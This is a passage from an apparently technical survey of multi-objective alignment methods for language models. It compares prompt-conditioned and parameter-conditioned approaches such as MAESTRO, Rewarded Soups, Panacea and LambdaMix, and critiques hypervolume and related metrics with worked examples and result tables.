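| (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (−2, 2) | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.83 |

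The average of $R$ is about 0.67, so the first and last responses are 0.17 above it and the middle two 0.17 below. Training starts at $\boldsymbol\alpha = (1, 1)$, where $\psi(1) \approx -0.58$ and $\psi(2) \approx 0.42$, and the last bracket reduces to $\log w_{j,i} + 1$. For harmlessness it equals 0.89, 0.49, 0.08 and −1.30. Therefore

$$\hat g_1 \approx \frac{0.166}{4}\,(0.89 - 0.49 - 0.08 - 1.30) \approx -0.041,$$

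and $\alpha_1$ becomes $e^{0.0041} \approx 1.004$. The batch is symmetric, so $\alpha_2$ changes by the same amount, and balanced preferences become slightly more likely.

If $R$ had been 0.4 for the first response, 0.6 for the last and 0.5 for the other two, the concentrations would have become 1.0055 and 0.9945, shifting the distribution towards harmlessness. Each step is small, and noisy with so few responses, but one pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails prompts allows about 470 steps. If every step matched the one in the table, both concentrations would end near 7.

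### What the ranks do

RiC and MO-ODPO both require the range of each reward, which MO-ODPO uses to rescale the scores. MAESTRO can update its distribution without the ranges because smoothed ranks always lie between 0 and 1. The ranks also don't depend on each reward's arbitrary zero point. With raw scores, adding a large constant to the helpfulness reward would make the model appear to do well on every preference that favours it, and training would concentrate on preferences that give helpfulness little weight.

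Lee and colleagues found that the exact form of the scores matters little. Rescaling each reward by its known range gave nearly the same fronts, and so did making the ranks sharper or smoother. They call the update a heuristic because each rank depends on the other preferences in the batch, so the update doesn't follow the exact gradient of the max-min objective.

A more basic problem is that the method counts a preference as badly served when its weighted reward is low, even if no better answer is available. In the table, the balanced preferences have low scores because middling rewards on both objectives give a middling sum. Similarly, in the mortgage example, a perfect model would give the student an answer with a weighted reward of 8.3, the banker one with 7.8 and the user with equal weights one with 6.5. The last user has the lowest reward but already gets the best available answer.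 A better measure would be the shortfall from the best attainable reward, but finding that requires a separate training run for each vector, which a conditioned model is supposed to avoid.

### Comparison with fixed distributions

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, using Llama-2 7B. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the best fixed distribution had concentrations of (5, 5). This matches the direction of Gupta and colleagues' result, which came from a different model and algorithm. MAESTRO's front was as wide as the one from (5, 5) and had a better trade-off at every point.

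For humor against helpfulness, (5, 5) was the worst choice and made the front collapse, while (0.5, 0.5) restored it. MAESTRO's lead over all three was much larger on this pair. A fixed distribution that favours the middle thus worked better for the pair with the stronger conflict (26% agreement between the reward models, against 38% for humor and helpfulness). With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence about how to choose a concentration.

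It isn't clear why adapting the distribution helps so much with humor. On BeaverTails, the weighted reward was far higher at the two ends than near the centre, and Lee and colleagues conclude that their method concentrates on interior trade-offs. But (5, 5) concentrates on them from the start, and it failed on humor. Perhaps the gradual change matters more than the final distribution. Karouzos and Aletras's schedule moves from the centre outwards instead and also produces wide fronts, so a direct comparison would be useful.

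No distribution of preference vectors can create a trade-off that the rewards do not offer. When Lee and colleagues paired faithfulness with a different model of summary quality, MAESTRO collapsed to a single point, and even separate RLHF runs spread out only slightly. They attribute this to the two reward models ordering responses almost independently. But those models agreed on 43.8% of response pairs, and the original two summary reward models agreed on 43.6%. The original models did yield a front, although many of its points were dominated, so rank agreement can't explain the different results.

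### Training cost

The table shows how much compute each method used to train Llama-2 7B on an A100 for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Two of the baselines have not come up before. Bone Soups trains its models on mixtures of the rewards before merging their parameters, and Panacea feeds the preference vector into the model's adapters.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
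| Multi-objective RLHF, eleven models | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| RiC | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups, two models | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

MAESTRO needs little compute because it trains one model once, and any fixed distribution would share that advantage. Adapting the distribution adds only eight responses to every 64. A developer could instead try three fixed distributions in about 27 GPU hours and keep the best. That is still practical at this scale, but none of the three matched MAESTRO on humor against helpfulness. MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on all three reward pairs on which Lee and colleagues compared it with the baselines.

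### The wording around the weights

MAESTRO's prompt lists the weights as percentages, followed by a short instruction to prefer the objectives with higher weights and a description of each objective. It describes a helpful response as thorough, professional and detailed, and a humorous one as brief and casual, with quick questions or playful asides.

On BeaverTails, removing these descriptions and leaving only the percentages narrowed the front at its extremes, especially for humor against helpfulness. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because humor and helpfulness conflict more, but by their own measure the two agree more often (35.6%) than harmlessness and helpfulness do (26.1%). A more likely reason is that the descriptions ask for opposite styles, so even before training the model may respond somewhat differently to different weights, and reinforcement learning can build on that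 difference. The word "humor" alone also barely indicates that the classifier favours short replies.

### Should the worst-off preference decide?

The max-min objective protects every preference vector, even those no user holds. In the example with easy and hard preferences, it selects the model that gives a lower reward on 90% of draws. If those draws reflect real users, the average reward per user is 0.24 points lower. A developer who knew that almost nobody wants a purely humorous medical assistant would have little reason to train for that preference.

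On the other hand, a uniform distribution is no better as an estimate of what users want, and maximising its average can leave a minority with a control that has no effect. Improving the result for the worst-served preference also does not have to lower the average. On both BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO had the best result for the worst-served preference and the highest average weighted reward over an even grid of preferences. However, an average over an even grid gives little evidence about a population in which most people want nearly the same thing.

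The same mathematics allows a compromise. Lee and colleagues define their objective for any set of candidate distributions before choosing the Dirichlet family, so a developer could instead restrict the set to distributions close to an estimate of what real users request. This would guard against errors in the estimate without giving equal protection to requests that nobody makes.

### Estimating what users want

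The settings that people choose in a deployed product, which are the obvious data to use, depend on the model they are using. If the middle of that model's range has collapsed, people who want a balance may settle for an extreme, and training the next model on their settings would make the collapse worse. Old settings also could not be reused directly after a change of reward model, because a weight of 0.7 would mean something different.

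Users can compare responses instead of stating their weights as numbers. In the MO-ODPO example, the preferred response changes at a helpfulness weight of about 0.56, so a user who follows a weighted sum and picks the more helpful response must have a weight above that. A second pair, for which the preference changes at a different weight, narrows the range further, and four well-chosen comparisons could in principle locate the weight to within about 0.06. In practice it would take more, because people are inconsistent and a pair in which one response is better on both objectives doesn't help estimate the weights. The data would also have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

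*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) uses a small set of a user's comparisons instead of preference weights. A second network turns these comparisons into adjustments to the language model's parameters. The choice of training distribution remains, because the mix of people who supplied the comparisons replaces the Dirichlet distribution.

Even good estimates of individual weights might not fit a single Dirichlet distribution. With two objectives, it can have one peak in the interior or concentrate near 0 and 1, but representing one group of users near 0.2 and another near 0.7 would take a mixture, like the one in *Data-Driven Preference Sampling for Pareto Front Learning*. The same person may also want a short answer about opening hours and a long one about a diagnosis. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) therefore predicts weights from each prompt, but, as Lee and colleagues point out, a single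 predicted vector doesn't cover a range of preferences. A developer who wants to train for its own users would need to know how their weights vary across kinds of questions.

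## Putting the preference in the prompt or in the model's parameters

With prompt conditioning, every user gets the same parameters, and the model has to learn what the preference weights in its input mean. Parameter conditioning avoids this step by using the preference vector to change the parameters, usually by mixing several trained versions of them. The user's question goes into the model unchanged.

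Researchers disagree about whether it works better to put the preference in the prompt or in the model's parameters. In 2024, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found prompt-conditioned models less steerable, but two later groups found that such models matched or beat merged models. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups testing different kinds of parameter conditioning.

### Averaging specialists

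Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective from the same starting point, which gives parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and mixes them in the user's proportions:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,\theta_i.$$

It isn't obvious that an average of two networks should behave like a compromise between them. The formula for the ideal solution of RLHF gives one reason. If specialist $i$ has reached the optimum for its own reward, then $\log\pi_i(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + r_i(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. For weights that add up to 1,

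$$\sum_i w_i \log\pi_i(y) = \log\pi_0(y) + \frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{r}(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant},$$

which is the optimum for the weighted reward. Mixing the specialists' log-probabilities for whole responses therefore gives the model that a separate RLHF run would aim for. Mixing parameters does the same only if the log-probabilities change in proportion to the parameters.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a long or a short answer. The long one scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 3 points lower on brevity, and $\beta = 1$. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on brevity, the ideal log-odds of the long answer are $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$, or a probability of 62%. Now suppose the log-odds are the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, since successive layers of a network multiply their effects.

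| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Log-odds $ab$ | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Helpfulness specialist | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Brevity specialist | 1 | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| Average at (0.7, 0.3) | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.34 | 42% |

Both specialists are exactly right, but their average ranks the short answer higher when the user's weights favour the long one. The error arises because changing $a$ alters the effect of $b$, and it is smaller when the specialists stay closer to the starting model.

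### Ways to repair the average

Erdogan removes the interaction between parameters by training a linear approximation of the network:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_j \tau_j\,\frac{\partial f(x;\theta_0)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters and $\tau_j$ is the learned change in parameter $j$. DPO learns one update for helpfulness and one for verbosity, and the user combines them as $\theta_0 + \lambda_1\tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2\tau_{\text{verb}}$. In the example above, the linear approximation at the starting model is simply $b$. The specialists would learn $b = 2$ and $b = -3$, and their mixture would be correct at 0.5.

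Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 pairs per objective and compared this linear method with ordinary DPO updates combined in the same way. On 100 prompts from HelpSteer2, the linear method gave higher helpfulness at similar or lower verbosity along almost the whole front. The gap was clearest outside the usual range of weights. When $\lambda_1$ stayed at 1 and $\lambda_2$ rose to 5, models with the ordinary updates changed abruptly or lost much of their helpfulness, while those with the linear updates changed smoothly.

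Erdogan also found the two updates almost perpendicular and took this as a sign that the objectives were cleanly separated. That is weak evidence, because even random vectors with this many entries are nearly perpendicular. Training took about 3.5 hours per objective on a V100, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO. The exact linearity holds only if the deployed model computes the derivative term for every token. Adding the updates to the parameters and running the normal network brings the interactions back. The experiment has no prompt-conditioned baseline, so it can help compare ways of merging models but can't show whether merging is better than putting the preference in the prompt.

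Bone Soups starts from less extreme specialists. With two objectives, it trains one expert with reward weights $(\beta, 1-\beta)$ and the other with $(1-\beta, \beta)$, where $\beta$ is now a mixing proportion, not the KL coefficient. It then corrects for this when merging. If the experts' training weights, mixed with coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, are to equal the user's weights, then

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = c_1\theta_1 + c_2\theta_2, \qquad c_1 = \frac{w_1 - (1-\beta)}{2\beta - 1}, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1.$$

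At $\beta = 0.7$, a request for (0.6, 0.4) gives coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25, while a request for (1, 0) gives 1.75 and −0.75, which extrapolates beyond both experts. At $\beta = 0.6$, the coefficients for (1, 0) grow to 3 and −2. This may be why Lee and colleagues saw the front collapse at 0.6, the value the original work recommends.

HoE, a hierarchical mixture of experts from 2026, extracts small adapters from existing single-objective models to use as experts, creates more by merging, and freezes them all. It then trains only the routers, which mix the experts closest to the stated preference. This takes little new training, but the single-objective models have to exist first, which the paper lists as its first limitation.

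### Training the mixture itself

In all these methods except HoE, the intermediate trade-offs come from a rule that no training run has tested. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), the 2024 method by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, trains the mixture instead:

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim P}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_{\theta(\mathbf{w})})\big], \qquad \theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i.$$

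Each training step draws a preference vector, mixes the parameters to match, and rewards the resulting model for its own responses. In the example with two parameters, training at (0.7, 0.3) would reveal the 42% and correct it. The mixing can also apply to only some parameters, with the rest shared across objectives. Gupta and colleagues report that sharing parameters this way gives similar performance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts such mechanisms to control how cautious a model is, describes CLP as putting the weights into the attention layers.

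Wang, Kidambi and colleagues compared conditioning through parameters with conditioning through the prompt alone, and also tried combining the two. The prompt-only model was less steerable and prone to collapse, though this result was sensitive to the choice of training preferences, as described earlier. Adding a prompt to the parameter mixture could further improve steerability.

Panacea also trains over sampled preferences but gives them a much smaller place in the model. Its adapters have the form of a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple one-directional parts, each with its own strength (the singular value). Some strengths are learned and shared, and the others are the user's weights times a learned scale $s$:

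$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sigma_j\,u_jv_j^\top + s\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,u'_i v_i'^\top.$$

Here $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, and $u$ and $v$ are learned vectors. The preference controls only one such part per objective in each matrix, and everything else is the same for every user.

LambdaMix, the method by Karouzos and Aletras introduced in the previous section, gives each objective a complete adapter of rank $r$:

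$$W(\mathbf{w}) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,B_iA_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and $B_iA_i$ is the product of two thin matrices. They train it with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the group, so it needs no value head. LambdaMix samples eight responses, standardises each reward within the group, adds the results up with the user's weights and standardises the sum again over the batch. When rewards conflict, the last step helps to keep a request for balance from pushing the model less than a request for an extreme.

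Training uses few preferences. The schedule cycles through (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random vector, all of which are pulled to the centre at the start of training. By update 30 of 500, the vector used for (1, 0) is already about (0.98, 0.02). Most of the eleven evaluation settings therefore rely on interpolation, as in Rewarded Soups, but between adapters that were trained together. On Qwen3.5-9B, ten of the eleven settings were on the model's own front.

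### Storage and mixed batches

Karouzos and Aletras counted what each method needs for two objectives on Qwen3.5-9B. A completion is one sampled response.

| Method | Training runs | Completions | Adapter parameters stored | Preferences served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
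| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Separate models | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Even the largest of these is under 0.4% of the model's 9 billion parameters, so specialists stored as adapters take up little space. Full models need far more storage, since two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 28 GB at 16-bit precision and each further objective adds 14 GB.

Servers usually process many users' requests together in a batch. With prompt conditioning, different preferences in one batch cause no difficulty, because the parameters are the same and only the text differs. Gupta and colleagues argue that parameter conditioning is expensive here, even with low-rank adapters, because the server has to build a new mixture for each query. They did not measure the cost, and for adapters it seems avoidable. For a layer's input $h$,

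$$W(\mathbf{w})h = W_0h + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i w_i\,B_i(A_ih),$$

so the server can run every adapter once for the whole batch and apply each user's weights to the outputs. For a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix, two adapters of rank 8 add about 0.8% to the multiplications. The real slowdown would be larger, since many small operations use a GPU inefficiently, and the serving software has to support different weights for each request. Gupta and colleagues' objection holds for fully fine-tuned specialists, where the same trick means running every model in full.

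Parameter conditioning is easy for a single user with a fixed preference, because the developer can merge the mixture into the base model once. The merged model runs at normal speed and needs no extra tokens.

Changing the preference in the middle of a conversation can force the model to reprocess earlier text, whether the preference is in the prompt or in the parameters. Models store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and new adapter weights make those results out of date. Changing a preference line at the start of the prompt has the same effect, because the results for all later text depend on that line. Putting the line at the end, as in Karouzos and Aletras's prompt-conditioned baseline, avoids most of the reprocessing.

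### Adding an objective later

Rewarded Soups is the most convenient method to extend to a new reward. The developer trains one new specialist, leaves the others alone and adds its parameters to the average. Erdogan's updates work the same way, while HoE also needs its routers retrained. With any of these methods, the new specialist may not mix well with the old ones.

Joint training makes it harder to add a new component by training it alone, because the components in CLP, Panacea and LambdaMix are trained to work together. Bone Soups has a similar problem because each of its experts is trained on a mixture of all the rewards.

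A prompt-conditioned model also needs more training to serve a new objective well, but it can sometimes serve one partially without any. Lee and colleagues took a Llama-2 7B model trained for harmlessness against helpfulness and changed only the prompt, to ask for humor against helpfulness. They also tried the reverse. The models traced most of a front on the pair they hadn't trained on, with four to five times the range that the same prompts produced in the fine-tuned starting model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns to act on stated preferences in general. The test was favourable, though, because both pairs include helpfulness and the prompt describes the new objective in words. A fixed set of adapters could not adjust to a new objective this way, because it would have no adapter for that objective.

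### Why the comparisons disagree

The two papers that favour prompts compared them mainly with specialists merged after training. Gupta and colleagues' comparison is well matched because both approaches used the same loss and two epochs of training in total, two for the single prompt-conditioned model and one for each of the two specialists. The merged specialists reached further at the ends of the front, while the prompt-conditioned model did better in between.

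Lee and colleagues gave all methods the same Llama-2 7B model, adapter size and data, and averaged the results over five seeds. The table shows hypervolumes. The first two pairs use BeaverTails, and the third uses Reddit TL;DR. MAESTRO is their prompt-conditioned model.

| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humor–helpful | Summary–faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
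| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO clearly performed best on dialogue, using about half the training compute of the merged methods, and tied with Bone Soups on summaries. It outperformed Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested. But MAESTRO also adapts its training preferences and describes each objective in the prompt, so the results support a well-developed prompt method rather than prompting in general.

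Neither paper included CLP. Gupta, Sullivan and Li had worked on CLP, but their parameter baselines were merged specialists. The only jointly trained mixture in either comparison is Panacea, in which the preference controls the least. The 2024 result and the later ones can therefore all be right, because a prompt may be less steerable than a jointly trained mixture but better than one assembled after training.

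Karouzos and Aletras tested all three kinds with GRPO. Their hypervolumes are on a different scale from Lee and colleagues' and can be compared only within a task.

| Task and model | Prompt | Merged specialists | Panacea | HoE | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness, harmlessness** | | | | | |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
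| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| **Maths, format instructions** | | | | | |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| **Rewriting, privacy** | | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
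| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

LambdaMix beat the prompt-conditioned model in all ten rows and the merged specialists in nine, despite using half as many completions as the specialists. The prompt-conditioned model beat the merged specialists in three rows and lost in seven. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B, its average scores varied by only 0.30 and 0.38 as the preference changed, less than a fifth of LambdaMix's range. This supports the 2024 finding. Some gaps are too small to be reliable, since the tests use as few as 111 rewriting tasks and the results don't include the spread across training seeds.

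It is more certain that LambdaMix is ahead than how far ahead it is. LambdaMix has twice as many adapter parameters as the prompt-conditioned model. The prompt also gives only labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and their weights, without describing the objectives, and Lee and colleagues found that removing such descriptions narrowed their front.

Training length probably matters too. A mixture of adapters responds to the preference weights as soon as the adapters differ, while a prompt-conditioned model first has to learn to use the weights in its prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the front was narrow after one epoch and widened later. Karouzos and Aletras also trained their prompt-conditioned model on far fewer prompts than Lee and colleagues did, about 4,000 with eight responses each compared with about 30,000 with one response each.

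The studies also started from different models. Compared with merging, the prompt did worst on the helpfulness and harmlessness task with Olmo, and that Olmo checkpoint appears to be a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions is less likely to follow reward weights in its prompt.

The choice of optimiser also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. Online DPO gave Gupta and colleagues a better front than REINFORCE on PaLM 2, while Lee and colleagues' version of online DPO collapsed on Llama-2. The effect of preference sampling is equally hard to isolate, because CLP drew its preferences uniformly, Gupta and colleagues tuned the distribution for each task, and MAESTRO adapts it during training. The 2024 prompt baseline may therefore have performed worse than prompt conditioning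 can. None of these groups made the most informative comparison, between a prompt-conditioned model like MAESTRO's and a jointly trained mixture.

### Text that competes with the preference

The prompts may explain much of the difference between Karouzos and Aletras's tasks. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the only instruction besides the preference line is to be a helpful assistant. In the maths task, the user's message lists "Additional output requirements you MUST follow", but the preference line may then give those requirements a weight of zero. The rewriting prompt asks for a "Balanced operating point" whatever the weights are. Instruction tuning probably makes a model more likely to follow these written instructions than the numeric weights when they conflict.

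On maths with Qwen3.6-27B, the prompt-conditioned model's accuracy varied by 7 percentage points across all preferences, compared with 48 for LambdaMix and 75 for the merged specialists. All three received the same contradictory instructions, but the adapters could override the text. The maths task is therefore a poor test of how well a model can learn to read preference weights, though it realistically shows what happens when a user's settings disagree with the rest of the prompt.

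Long prompts may cause a milder form of the same problem. Lee and colleagues attributed MAESTRO's larger lead on BeaverTails to that dataset's longer prompts, but this explanation came after the fact, and BeaverTails also has more harmful questions and fewer training examples than HH-RLHF. The result doesn't show that prompt conditioning generally fails on long prompts, because MAESTRO is prompt-conditioned and did best on BeaverTails. The maximum length in those experiments was 512 tokens, far less than a long document or conversation.

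Parameter conditioning has an advantage in principle, because the preference weights affect every token, however far it is from the start. Castillo and colleagues used a separate control channel that later text could not alter, and it resisted attempts to override it better than labels in the prompt did. A direct test for preference vectors would put the same questions after increasing amounts of irrelevant text and measure how much the scores still change with the preference weights.

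## Measuring the Pareto front of a single conditioned model

Nearly all the empirical fronts in these studies come from a sweep. The researchers fix a grid of preference vectors, and the model answers the same held-out prompts with each one. The reward models score the responses, and the average scores for each vector give one point on the plot. The researchers then connect the points in order of weight. Lee and colleagues use 11 vectors for two objectives, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and 13 for three.

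The BeaverTails test split has about 3,000 prompts, so eleven vectors can require 33,000 responses from every trained model. Some researchers reduce this work. *MATO* (2026), which adjusts the trade-off while the model generates text, uses steps of 0.2, and Erdogan averages over 100 prompts. Lee and colleagues, like He and colleagues, stop each response at 128 tokens, or about 95 words, so their fronts don't cover longer answers.

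### Why the curve is only an estimate

A sweep measures one trained model at a few preference vectors. It can't locate the true Pareto front, because better training might still move the points outwards.

Each point also has a sampling error. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.02 for 3,000 prompts. Using the same prompts for every vector makes comparisons between vectors more precise, because differences between prompts largely cancel out.

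Some points may not belong on the front, since one setting can score worse than another on both objectives. If the plot joins every point in order of weight, the curve doubles back where this happens. Plotting only the non-dominated points hides this and also overstates the model's performance, because points whose measurement errors raise their scores are more likely to remain.

### Hypervolume and weighted rewards

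Hypervolume reduces the curve to one number. Let $\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{w})$ be the model's average scores when the prompt states $\mathbf{w}$, and let $\mathbf{z}$ be a reference point that is worse than all of them. Each point on the front forms a box with $\mathbf{z}$ at the opposite corner, and the hypervolume is the size of the region that the boxes cover together:

$$\text{HV} = \text{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{w}} \,[\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{w})]\Big).$$

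Suppose a model scores (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.1) at three preference vectors, and the reference point is the origin. The box from the origin to the first point has area $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The second point adds a strip of width 0.4 and height 0.6, with area 0.24, and the third adds a strip of width 0.3 and height 0.1, with area 0.03. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 0.45.

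A second model ignores the preference vector and always scores (0.7, 0.7). Its hypervolume is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, higher than the first model's 0.45, although its users have no control over the trade-off. Hypervolume measures how good the available scores are, regardless of which preference vector produced each point. The first model's hypervolume would still be 0.45 if the labels on its points were swapped, so that a request for the first objective delivered the second.

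Three other measures are computed from the weighted reward $s(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{J}(\mathbf{w})$, the reward a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ gets by stating them in the prompt. Papers report its average over the grid of preference vectors (often called the "inner product"), its minimum, which is the weighted reward for the worst-served preference, and the gap between its maximum and minimum.

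With preference vectors (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), the first model's weighted rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, so its average is 0.8, its minimum 0.6 and its gap 0.3. The second model gets 0.7 for all three. The first model responds to the preference and has the better average, but the second has the better minimum and gap even though it ignores the preference. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the gap on its own.

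### Order and spacing

*Bone Soups* (2025), which introduced the merging method of that name, tests control more directly with an order score. This is the share of all pairs of preference vectors for which every objective's average score moves in the same direction as its weight.

He and colleagues use Kendall's tau, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. For two objectives, they apply it to each point's angle from a fixed reference point rather than to the scores. Suppose more weight on humor moves the humor and helpfulness scores from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0). Measured from (−2, −2), the reference point in their code, the new point's angle is closer to the humor axis, so the pair counts as correct even though the humor score fell. A tau of 1 therefore shows that the balance between the objectives follows the weights,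 but not that putting more weight on an objective raises its score.

Other measures describe how the points lie along the curve. *Panacea* (2024) uses sparsity and spacing, along with hypervolume and the average weighted reward. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring points, and spacing is the standard deviation of each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower values of both are supposed to be better because they indicate smooth, even transitions. He and colleagues report the average distance between all pairs of points, where higher is better. The table shows these measures for the two invented models.

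| Measure | Better if | Responds to the preference | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from the origin | higher | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Average weighted reward | higher | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Worst weighted reward | higher | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Gap | lower | 0.30 | 0 |
| Order score | higher | 1 | 0 |
| Sparsity | lower | 0.30 | 0 |
| Spacing | lower | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average pairwise distance | higher | 0.72 | 0 |

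The model that ignores the preference scores better on five of the eight. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on multi-objective reinforcement learning, warns that sparsity has this problem because it looks favourable when a front has collapsed to one point. *Bone Soups* notes that a wider front usually raises both sparsity and spacing, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) adds that sparsity is less convincing with only a few points.

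Real results show the same pattern. *Bone Soups* compared four methods on the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, using Llama-2 7B and HH-RLHF. RiC had the best sparsity, 0.07 compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the others, but the lowest hypervolume, 0.45 compared with 1.06 to 1.24.

On summaries, RiC had the highest hypervolume, 1.23 against 1.12 for Bone Soups, and the highest average weighted reward. But only 45 of its 55 pairs of settings were in the right order, and only six of its eleven points were non-dominated. A user at any of the other five settings could have got better average scores by stating different weights. All eleven Bone Soups points were non-dominated and in the right order, so it is probably the better choice for users who can't try several settings, and RiC for those who can.

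### Reference points, scales and grids

The choice of reference point can change which model has the larger hypervolume. Of the two invented models, the one that responds to the preference is behind when hypervolume is measured from the origin, by 0.45 to 0.49. The models tie at 0.64 from (−0.1, −0.1), and the responsive model is ahead from (−0.5, −0.5), by 1.60 to 1.44. The extremes of a front add more to the hypervolume when the reference point is more distant.

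Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score any method reached on each objective and subtracting a tenth of the range. This rule is common, but it makes the result depend on which methods are compared. With only the two invented models, the reference point is (0.13, 0.02), and the model that ignores the preference wins by 0.39 to 0.32. If a third model with scores of (−0.5, −0.5) is added, the reference point moves to (−0.64, −0.64), and the order of the first two reverses. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes another problem. If the reference point is too close, any solution beyond it contributes nothing, which is a risk when methods differ widely.

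The theory also requires a distant enough reference point. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) points out that the true Pareto front has the highest hypervolume only if the reference point is worse than every point on that front.

Changing a reward's unit does less harm. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, notes that rescaling an objective leaves the ranking of fronts unchanged, provided that the reference point is rescaled with it. Tripling every humor score, for example, triples every hypervolume. A non-linear change can alter the ranking. Lee and colleagues score humor with a classifier's raw output, so a rise from 0 to 2 counts as much as one from 2 to 4. If the scores were converted to probabilities, the first rise would count for more, because it would be from 50% to 88% and the second only from 88% to 98%.

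The worst weighted reward and the gap also depend on where each reward has its zero. Suppose we add 1 to every score on the first objective, which changes nothing about the responses. The worst weighted reward becomes 0.9 for the invented model that responds to the preference and stays at 0.7 for the other model, so their order reverses. Both gaps become 1.0. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so these two measures are hard to interpret on raw scores. The average weighted reward is safer in this respect, because on a symmetric grid the added constant raises it equally for every model.

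The grid of weights matters because extra points can only enlarge the region that a front covers. He and colleagues warn against comparing their hypervolumes for new weights with those for the training weights, because the new weights leave parts of the front uncovered. Those gaps would lower the new values, but the values are higher. On humor against helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume rises from 14.2 with the training weights to between 17.0 and 19.7 with the new ones, and RiC's rises from 6.7 to between 16.3 and 16.7. A more distant reference point would have this effect, and they used (−3, −3) for the new weights. Whatever the reason, MOC's hypervolume is more than twice RiC's with the training weights but only 2% to 21% higher with the new ones.

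Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable. For harmlessness against helpfulness on Llama-2 7B, RiC has a hypervolume of 0.45 in *Bone Soups*, 6.60 in Lee and colleagues' results and 9.26 in He and colleagues'. The rankings also conflict: on HH-RLHF, He and colleagues put RiC slightly ahead of Rewarded Soups, while *Bone Soups* puts it far behind. The reference point can't fully explain this, because RiC's average weighted reward was also much lower in *Bone Soups*, at 1.09 against 1.70. Differences in training probably matter as well.

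### Five methods over five seeds

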